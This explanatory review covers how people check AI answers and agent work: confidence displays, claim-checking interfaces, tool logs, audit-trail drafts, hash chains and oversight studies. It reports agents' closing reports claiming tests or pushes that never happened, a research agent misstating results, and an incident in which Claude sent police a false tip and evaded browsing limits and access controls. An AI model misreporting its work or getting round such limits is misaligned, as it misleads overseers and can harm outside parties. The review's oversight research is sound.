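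Two-sided explanations could also be more specific. In the paper's sample, the answer to a calculus problem is correct, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but doesn't show that the answer contains any of them. A warning like that could apply to almost any calculation, so it may make people more cautious without telling them where to look.

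Participants also said whether each display helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, the highest share for any display, and 56.5% of reasoning traces. Yet the one-sided explanations had the weakest claim to be faithful, because a different model wrote them without seeing any of the original model's reasoning. The traces at least came from the model that produced the answer.

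When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. An unhelpful trace may itself be a warning sign, since a model that is making a mistake may write a confusing one. A product team that chose displays by asking users what helped would discard that signal.

### What people do with a confidence score

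Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence scores in 2020 on an older kind of AI system that made predictions. According to Palod and colleagues, the scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

The same thing could happen in the librarian's calibration test. Someone who places the same high trust in all 50 answers marked 95% is responding sensibly to the score but will still accept the six wrong ones.

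A confidence score improves a decision only if a low score leads people to do something better than accept the answer. Suppose the plaque writer would guess the right year 30% of the time without help. If the only choices are to guess or to accept an answer marked 40%, the writer should accept the answer. The score becomes useful once the writer can look up the date in the archive, because it shows which answers are most worth checking.

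When an answer has no score, people have to judge its reliability from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Steyvers and colleagues, compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues, readers overestimated the answers' accuracy when they saw the model's default explanations. A model may therefore have a usable estimate of its own accuracy that readers don't see. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that when Theta was wrong, adding an explanation raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

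Displays also need to do more than make people doubtful. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which several ways of changing how much people rely on a model's advice reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. A display that makes people accept fewer answers, right or wrong, has the opposite fault to a persuasive explanation, but it would look like a success in a test that measured only how often people accept wrong answers.

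### Displays built for checking

Some newer displays are meant to make answers easier to check rather than more convincing. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an answer and its source papers into single claims and matches them. The interface marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

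The team tested PaperTrail on 26 NASA researchers, who each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one text and, for the other, ordinary citations that opened the relevant source passage. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. It had no clear effect on how much they changed the text or how confident they were in the result, and they found it harder to use than the ordinary citations.

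Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people grew more sceptical without acting on it. Time pressure could explain this, since participants had about 20 minutes for each text and had to learn an unfamiliar interface. The result could also come from how the team measured behaviour, using a score that starts at 1 for an unedited text and falls in proportion to the number of words changed, ignoring common words such as "the".

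Suppose the measure counts 150 words in a text, and one of them is a wrong crew size. Someone who corrects it scores 149/150, or 0.993, almost the same as someone who changes nothing. Someone who rewrites half the text for style without fixing the error scores about 0.5. The measure doesn't count errors, so the study can't show whether PaperTrail helped people catch them. A group of 26 is also too small to rule out a moderate effect on editing.

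Any display of this kind also depends on software that finds the claims. PaperTrail's software found 88% of the claims that people had marked by hand in one set of papers, and 62% of those that a language model had marked in another. A missed claim gets no warning, which a user may take as a sign that the claim is sound.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to help users choose what to check in a long answer. Its interface lists the doubtful parts in order of priority. For each one, it explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it, such as a web search for a date. The study compared this interface with a simpler display that used the same signals from the model to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

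The 18 participants imagined that they were preparing background material for a teammate. They worked on one AI-written text with each display and could check only five items per text. On average, they used 1.75 of the five checks on error-free text with the sentence labels, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. The whole task took an average of 28.8 minutes with the labels and 22.3 minutes with U-Lens.

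Participants found it easier to spot a suspicious statement than to decide whether it was true. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance. With U-Lens, they did write better notes for the teammate about what they had checked and what remained uncertain.

This is the clearest change in checking behaviour in any of these studies, and it came from a display that showed people where to start. Several participants said the sentence labels flagged too much and left them to decide what to check first. PaperTrail also gave its users more to look at, but the two studies measured things too different to establish which display works better.

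U-Lens had favourable test conditions. The texts came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the researchers left out any that were nearly free of errors. When errors are common, a list of suspicious passages will usually contain real ones. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the warnings would probably be false alarms, and users might learn to ignore them.

Six participants also worried that jumping between marked passages broke up their reading or drew attention away from the rest, and one admitted reading the unmarked text less carefully. The accuracy figures cover only the five items each person chose to check, so they exclude any errors missed elsewhere. A fuller test would use texts with known errors, some in passages that U-Lens doesn't mark, and count how many errors remain when the teammate receives the text.

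## Checking what a tool log records and who wrote it

An agent can edit a file, fill in a form or send a message while its user is away. Many products have an activity panel where the user can check what the agent did, but the panel can mix text from the software that ran the tools with text from the model that called them.

### Three records of the same work

Suppose the librarian asks an agent to find the year the Calder Street Bridge opened, confirm it in the newspaper supplement, correct the library's catalogue and email the town clerk. (This task is invented too.) The software that runs the tools keeps a log, shortened here:

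| Entry | Time | Tool and input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Search: "Calder Street Bridge opening date" | Eight results with snippets |
| 2 | 10:02:14 | Open: town history page | Page text, which gives 1931 |
| 3 | 10:02:20 | Open: newspaper supplement | Error: file too large |
| 4 | 10:02:31 | Catalogue: set opening year to 1931 | Saved |
| 5 | 10:02:40 | Email: message to town clerk | Saved as draft |

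While it works, the agent writes a running commentary, such as "Next I'll check the supplement to confirm the year." When it stops, it writes a closing report: "I confirmed 1931 in two sources, corrected the catalogue and emailed the town clerk."

Two of the three claims in that report are false, because the supplement never opened and the email is still a draft. The commentary fairly described what the agent was about to try, but someone who skims it afterwards could easily take it as evidence that the check took place.

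The software writes the log, while the model writes the commentary and the closing report. A tester who can't tell which of the three a panel shows can give the agent a task that will fail, such as opening a missing file, and see which lines mention the error. The tester can also send the agent to a page on the library's own website and compare the panel with the web server's record of visits.

### How closing reports compare with logs

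Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared all three records from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers treated the agent's final message as its report, had a language model split it into claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log.

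On average, the reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions, almost entirely because the reports were so short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so even a perfectly accurate report of that length would cover at most 4 of the 59 actions, or 7%.

The study's other measure of completeness has the same problem. A model read only the report and tried to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its F1 score averaged 0.20, with a median of 0.14, and the paper concludes that a reader could recover about a fifth of the agent's actions. But a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59, and few users want a report that mentions every file the agent read.

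The study gives weaker evidence on whether the claims are true. A hand check of 99 claims against the logs found support for 36. The researchers chose the 99 from claims that their matching rules couldn't settle and spread the sample across an automatic judge's different verdicts, so 36% doesn't estimate how many claims are true in general. The automatic judge found support for 66 of the same 99 and agreed with the hand labels only 56% of the time. It rated 35.3% of all the claims in the study as unsupported, but the researchers rightly draw no conclusion from that figure.

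One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no push. Others gave counts, such as 62 new tests, that a user could not confirm from the log. Some of these claims may describe work that happened outside the session, but the log contains no evidence for them.

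Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that when agents depart from their plans, their reports drift back towards the plan. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test, but instead reads, edits and edits again, then reports that it read, edited and tested. All three reported steps match the plan in order and two match the log, so the study's index of drift is 3/3 − 2/3, or one third. Across 2,327 sessions, this index rose with the distance between plan and log (correlation 0.55).

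Part of that correlation comes from how the index is calculated. The index can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan, because if the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of reported steps that matches the plan also matches the log. The drift may well be real, since it would produce reports like "All tests pass" when no tests were run, but the correlation makes the evidence for it seem stronger than it is.

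A brief report was also a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where that happened left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than reports from other sessions.

### What a usable entry contains

Someone who wants to check the agent's report against a log needs six things in each entry:

| Part of the entry | What it lets a reader check |
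|---|---|
| Time | Whether an approval came before the action |
| Tool | Which program acted |
| Exact input | What the agent searched for, submitted or changed |
| Full result | Whether the action worked, and what text the model received |
| Identity and authority | Which agent acted, for whom, and with what permissions |
| Approval | Who allowed the action, and when |

People are most tempted to leave results out of a log, because results take up the most space and often contain private information. Without the results column, entry 3 in the librarian's log would look like a page the agent had read and entry 5 like a message it had sent, so the log would appear to confirm both false claims. A list of calls without results can still show that an agent never opened a page it cites, but the result is needed to show what an opened page contained that day.

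Two proposals from 2026 would standardize such entries. Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Neither is a standard, because an IETF draft is only work in progress and expires after six months at most.

The earlier one, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), dates from May and was due to expire on 19 November. It proposes separate records for conversations with the user, actions, handing work to another agent, and changes in permission. Its sample records show why times and permissions should be recorded together. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another, with the same session identifier, the user approves write access to the calendar at 10:02. The mismatch is presumably accidental, but in a real log an auditor would want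 to know how the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before it had permission.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft from August, requires twelve fields in every log entry, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action. The last of these matters for approvals because a log that records a refusal only after the event can't show that the refusal prevented anything.

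In Sharif's draft, the audit trail holds a *hash* of each input and output, a fixed-length code that software calculates from the data. The raw inputs and outputs are not allowed in the trail. An auditor with only the trail could see that a search tool ran at 10:02:11 and succeeded, but not what it searched for. Companies may keep the original text in a separate system linked to the trail. If they delete it, the hash can confirm that a copy someone else kept matches the original, but it can't recover the text. This is a sensible compromise for a bank with sensitive customer data, but a trail of hashes is close to useless for a user who wants to check an answer.

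### Who writes the log

An agent that keeps its own log can leave things out of it. Sharif's draft permits this kind of logging, *self-recording*, only at the lowest two of five trust levels, where the log's opening entry should declare it. At higher levels, the draft recommends *independent recording* by a separate component, such as a gateway that logs every request from the agent before forwarding it.

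Kuehlewind and Birkholz take the idea further with a design in which the user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent's side records its decisions, and the outside service records the request as it arrived. They accept that an agent's own record is useful for monitoring, but it can't by itself prove anything to a third party.

If the company that sells the agent also runs the gateway, the log is independent of the model but not of the company, which may prefer a clean record. Sharif's claim that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records" is therefore too generous. Kuehlewind and Birkholz are more careful, warning about collusion when one operator fills several roles and stating that their design doesn't solve cases where every operator colludes or a service refuses to record what it received.

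For an ordinary user, the best available check on a tool log is often to consult the service or person the tool contacted. For example, a librarian can check whether an agent emailed the town clerk by looking in the sent folder or asking the clerk.

### What a hash chain can detect

Hashes can also make it hard to rewrite a log unnoticed. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice even a one-letter change gives a different one. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Sharif's draft uses hashes of 64 characters. With invented hashes of four characters, the first three entries in the librarian's log would look like this:

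| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the opening date | None | 7c1f |
| 2 | Open the town page: page text | 7c1f | a09e |
| 3 | Open the supplement: error | a09e | 52d4 |

Suppose someone later changes the search in entry 1. The entry's hash becomes 3b88, which does not match the 7c1f stored in entry 2. Replacing 7c1f with 3b88 changes entry 2's hash, so it no longer matches the a09e stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also leaves a mismatch, because entry 3 still contains entry 2's hash.

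No later entry contains a hash of the last one, so if the log stops at entry 3, someone could change "error" to "page text" there and no stored hash would expose the change. Someone who controls the whole log could also alter any entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Sharif's draft deals with this by ending each session with a combined hash, and it recommends storing that hash in a separate system. This works only if the person altering the log can't also alter the hash stored there.

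A chain also can't detect an entry that was never written or one that was false from the start. If the software never records the email in entry 5, the remaining entries still link correctly. An agent that keeps its own log could falsely record that the supplement opened, and correcting that entry later would break the chain. Checking the hashes shows whether the log has changed since it was written, but its accuracy depends on who wrote it and what they could observe.

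Hashing also protects privacy less than the draft suggests. The draft states that nobody can work back from a hash to the original data, which is true for long, unpredictable text. But if the data is just a year, anyone can hash every year since 1800 and see which one matches.

### Linking claims to evidence

Even a complete and accurate list of actions doesn't show which of them supports which sentence in a report. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main obstacle to checking the work of research agents. A reader can read a report in minutes but needs much longer to trace each claim to its evidence.

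One of their examples involves The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The goal of one project was to reduce the computing cost of training a model without losing accuracy. The experiments increased both accuracy and cost, so they missed the goal, yet its paper presented the result as improved training efficiency. A log could record every experiment correctly, and a reader would still find the error only by comparing the paper's conclusion with the cost measurements.

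Rasheed and colleagues propose that an agent link each claim to specific evidence and record how the two are related, including any conflict. The claim that the bridge "opened in 1931" would link to the supporting sentence on the town's page and to any search result that gives 1932. The claim that two sources agree would link to only one source, because the supplement never opened. The agent would check these links while writing the report rather than after publication.

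The paper suggests judging such systems on provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. Roughly, these measure whether claims have links, whether the links support the claims, whether conflicts are visible, and how much work an audit takes. Audit effort is a welcome addition because most of the citation studies described earlier don't measure how long a reader needs to check a claim.

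As with ordinary citations, the model can attach these links after reaching its conclusion, so even sound links don't prove where the conclusion came from. Users can see a conflict between sources only if the agent found the conflicting page and recorded it.

Software can do much of the work of linking an agent's claims about its own actions to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest connecting each reported outcome to the action that verified it and marking outcomes that have no such action. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning if the log contained no test run. Software can check for a test command without judging what the evidence means.

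### Why the agent chose an action

A log records what an agent did but not why. In the original bridge example, the list of searches couldn't show where the assistant got the year in its second query. A more detailed log would include the full results of the first search. If those results didn't mention 1931, the assistant must have got the year from somewhere else. If they did, it could have got the year from them or from another source.

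Sharif's draft includes an entry type for decisions, with optional fields for a hash of the agent's reasoning, a confidence score and the number of alternatives it considered. In the draft's sample log, an agent approves a £500 payment with a confidence of 0.97 after considering two alternatives. An independent gateway writes the sample's entries, but it can record only what passes through it, so it would have to get those two numbers from the agent. An independent log can therefore contain a self-reported score, and it is still uncertain what such scores measure. The hash of a reasoning trace can show that nobody has altered the text, but not that the text faithfully describes the agent's reasoning.

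Finding out why requires an experiment like those used to test citations. A log with full results makes the experiment much easier because the tester can replay the session from the saved inputs with one thing changed, which is impossible if the log keeps only hashes.

### A false police tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. An automated test had the model make up and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page did not describe a suspect.

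The test's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban submitting forms. An automatic check for logins or purchases would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's test logs held a record of the event from the start, but the company found it only on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. It had never reached an investigator. There was one record on the agent's side and another at the service, which is close to what Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend, but nobody acted on either for more than two months. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

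Anthropic used the records to establish what the model had written and when, and the police used them to confirm it. But the records didn't stop the tip from being sent, and a spam filter, not a reviewer, kept it from detectives.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case along with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a fee or access token that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. The report doesn't include the number of incidents Anthropic found or transcripts it reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, so it can't show how common such actions are.

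The delay was partly due to the order of the search. Rijo reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests and looked first for serious incidents, and only later at milder cases on real websites. Starting with the most dangerous tests was reasonable, but it meant the review reached an apparently harmless one late.

The number of transcripts is also a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that it should have included. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for the evaluator METR, and the transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

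Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript without stopping would need more than 17 years, so a company at this scale has to use software for most of the review. The reliability of the result depends on how many incidents the software misses, and finding four known cases again is a very small test of that.

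Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring catches this kind of behaviour. The company says the new tools blocked every case in its October report, which is encouraging, but unfamiliar cases are harder to catch.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 also requires those organizations to monitor how the systems operate, so keeping the logs would not be enough on its own.

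An assistant that answers questions about local history would not normally count as high-risk. Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't give users a right to see the log.

The Act doesn't prescribe a log format, and Sharif wrote the *Agent Audit Trail* draft partly to supply one. The draft is a poor guide to the law, though. It presents four items, including the reference database and the people who verified a match, as general requirements, but the Act requires them only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It also includes a duty to follow recognized standards in its account of Article 12. That duty was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal but is not in the final article.

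The draft also says the Act applies in full from 2 August 2026, but this date needs checking. It was the original date for most high-risk duties, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The draft doesn't mention this proposal, so an organization that needs to know when its logging duty starts should check the Act's current text for amendments.

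## Finding out whether people catch an agent's errors by reading its log

The log of the librarian's agent shows that the newspaper supplement never opened and that the email is still a draft. A user who reads it has enough information to reject the agent's closing report. Only an experiment with people can show how often users would reject it.

### How to run the test

The librarian could take 40 finished agent tasks, confirm the results are right, and plant one error in each of 20. An error might be a search filter the agent didn't set, or an adult price used for a child. Volunteers should be able to find each error with the material they receive, but some errors should produce no warning in the log.

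Each volunteer sees each task once. Half see only the closing report, and half also see the full log. The groups swap displays on the next task so that both displays are tested on a mix of easy and hard tasks. The volunteers say whether the result is right, why they think so, and how confident they are. Their reasons matter because someone can reject a faulty result by objecting to a step that was correct.

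Here are some invented results:

| Display | Planted errors found | Correct results rejected | Minutes per task | Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing report | 40% | 5% | 1 | 4.0 |
| Report and full log | 60% | 15% | 5 | 5.5 |

The log looks less useful once the librarian considers how rarely the agent fails. If 10 of 200 tasks contain an error, people with the log would find six errors instead of four, but they would also spend 13 more hours and reject 19 more correct results.

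To learn whether people catch an agent's errors, researchers have to test them on errors, not just on what the log contains. *AgentGUI* (2026) timed eight people as they looked up key information in records of agents' research tasks. This measures how quickly people find what a researcher asks for, but noticing a mistake that nobody has mentioned is harder.

### Three studies of a browsing agent

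*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface lists every step the agent takes, along with explanations, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, the researchers planted no errors. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among the attempts that finished, the participant and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 appetizer lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

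The agent's mistakes were small but changed the results. In six aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. Participants also found the step list long and repetitive.

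The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks:

- a *flowchart* of the agent's main actions;
- a *citation* summary, which explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots;
- a *specification*, which listed the task's requirements, marked as met or unmet, and the assumptions behind the answer.

Participants judged whether each answer was correct. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

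| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification, but they also took longest with it. Each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, so the specification may have led because its tasks were easier. People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more useful evidence. They most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart gives that impression most directly.

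For the final study, the researchers built a new view around the specification. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this view and four with the original step list. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

Accuracy was 73% with the step list and 77% with the new view. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from right answers, where false alarms fell from two to none.

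When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new view and 271 with the step list, though a difference of that size could be chance in such a small study. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new view, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the step list. There were only 11 such judgments for each interface, but the result is worrying because a confident user has less reason to look again.

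*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different study design. The HANSEL tool picks out the pages that an agent's answer depends on and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's filters and search terms still applied. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and an ordinary chat window with source links for the other four. Both included the step list.

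| Interface | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI's step list | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 4.2 |
| The new view | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 4.6 |
| Chat window with source links | 17 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 4.8 |
| HANSEL | 19 of 28 | 27 of 28 | 6.1 |

In the HANSEL study, people had to submit the right answer themselves, so they had to correct errors as well as notice them. They took 130 seconds on average to reach right answers with HANSEL, compared with 168 with the chat window. They saved time without losing accuracy, which is a real benefit, but their confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

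Both studies are too small to rule out a moderate effect on how many errors people catch. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the difference in the share caught has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task, which may have reduced the difference between interfaces. Some said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Failures with and without a warning

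*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether people look harder when something visibly goes wrong. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the checks, which the researchers call a *silent defect*.

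Participants reviewed code rather than a log, but a passing check can mislead people in the same way as a log entry marked "success". Participants had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

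Few of them simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required check, but often the extra checking could not have revealed the defect. They reran the example supplied with the task, or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A *diagnostic* check, meaning one that can expose the defect, would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance was zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed the error.

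The researchers traced how far people got with the silent defects:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. They missed defects most often because their checks had nothing to do with the task's particular risks, but in five cases they misread evidence that was on their screen.

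A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people saw the second order, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, it matters a great deal for agents that usually succeed, because their users will rarely have just seen a failure.

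After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 before. More of their checks addressed the task's requirements, though they didn't check more often. Their average confidence hardly changed. The earlier rate is probably the better guide to everyday use, because users seldom learn which of the results they accepted were wrong.

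### How developers review agents at work

Outside a laboratory, nobody tells users that half of the results may be wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent's log as it worked. Most review came afterwards, and some of it was strict. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer knowing how the code worked. Many others used shortcuts:

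- They judged the work by the agent's plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

These shortcuts are understandable because agents produce a lot of code, other people's code is slow to read, and every correction means another review, since the agent may have changed something else. One developer approved the plan and looked at the result, but said of the steps in between, "I don't go through it line by line."

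But evidence from elsewhere counts against at least two of the shortcuts. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps in their stated plans, so a good plan is weak evidence of good work. And every silent defect in the programming experiment had passed the automatic checks.

The interviews are more than a year old, and they can't measure how many errors the developers missed by taking the shortcuts. The developers had also split their work into small tasks, which made it easier to skip the log. They would probably miss more errors by skimming the log of a longer task.

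### Overseeing an agent while it works

Stepping in during a task could prevent harm that people can only discover in a later review. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 participants supervising an agent on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they were involved.

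The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer such actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred. The interviews suggest that intervening depended partly on whether people recognized that a risky moment needed their judgment.

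### Why people miss the errors

Length is the most obvious cause. In 96 runs by web agents, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 12 steps, only three of which were needed to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies repeatedly complained about the amount of text.

Yet a log's length probably does more to explain how long people spend checking it than why they miss errors. HANSEL cut the number of pages to inspect by more than half, and the new Magentic-UI view took readers directly to the relevant steps. Both seem to have saved time, but neither clearly helped people catch more wrong answers.

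Unstated assumptions are harder to see, because a log contains what the agent did and not the alternatives it passed over. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption. One happened to be watching at the right moment, and the agent had asked the other about it.

People may also not have decided what counts as success. The aquarium's price changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Another participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that was "probably good enough". An experimenter who plants errors should therefore choose tasks with one defensible answer, though this makes the test easier than much real work.

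The best-supported explanation for missed errors is that readers get a record of the agent's steps when they need proof of the result. Each step can look sensible even when the result is wrong. The pizza log gave a convincing account of what the agent had tried to add to the cart, but readers would have had to check the cart itself to see what was in it.

### Checking the result and stating assumptions

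Instead of reading the log, a user can check the result directly by opening the shopping cart, looking in the sent folder, or running the code on a case where a likely mistake would show. In the programming experiment, people fixed 26 of 40 silent defects when they examined a risk specific to the task, and 2 of 31 when they didn't. The researchers didn't assign people to one kind of check or the other, so some of that gap must reflect differences in skill and task difficulty. Checking directly is still the most promising remedy for an ordinary user, provided the user can inspect the result.

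Reading the log works less well when the error is an omission. A user can confirm the price of the apartment an agent found, but has to repeat the search to find out whether a cheaper one exists. HANSEL helps because the user can correct a filter on the page the agent used. In one of the study's examples, the agent had searched Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user only had to change the location.

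Participants liked seeing an agent's assumptions, and a few used them to find errors. But the controlled study found no rise in errors caught, even though the researchers wrote the lists by hand. The lists were also based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the new view marked it with a green tick. These ticks may well have contributed to the misplaced confidence. Software that generates the lists could add more mistakes.

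Having the agent state its assumptions before it starts may work better, since plan-based strategies reduced problematic actions in Chen and colleagues' comparison. However, the agent may not know in advance what it will have to assume. The question of residency, for example, arose only when it reached the aquarium's ticket page.

### Asking for approval

An approval step makes the agent stop before it does something the user can't undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the safeguard to the stakes. Ordinary browsing may need only a log and a later check, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, confirmation or explicit approval. The paper also recommends choosing reversible actions where possible, such as saving a message as a draft. The librarian's agent saved the email to the town clerk as a draft, so the user can read it before it goes out.

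Approving actions uses up a reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer who has approved 300 routine actions and is likely to approve a dangerous one out of habit. In the same paper, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by whether they were too risky to run automatically, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A product that asks for approval of every action somebody considers risky will therefore ask many people about actions that don't worry them.

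Approval also can't reveal an assumption that the request leaves out. For example, a user who approves a hypothetical request to "buy four annual passes for $400" may check the total and never learn that the agent guessed one of the prices. Approval is most justified when the action itself is dangerous, as with a payment or a deletion.

### Having a second model read the log

Another model can read every line of a log without getting tired. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how well models find the decisive mistake in a failed task. The benchmark used 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each, from a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock.

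The second model reads the whole log, is told that the task failed, and may replace one action. The software restores the simulation to the moment before that action and runs the original agent five times with the replacement. It also runs the agent five times with its original action, to account for successes that would have happened without the replacement. If the agent succeeds in three of five runs with the replacement and none without it, the score is 60 percentage points.

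The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, although its lead over the others could be due to chance. There were five failures that no model repaired. So a model that knows a task failed can often find a useful correction, but not always.

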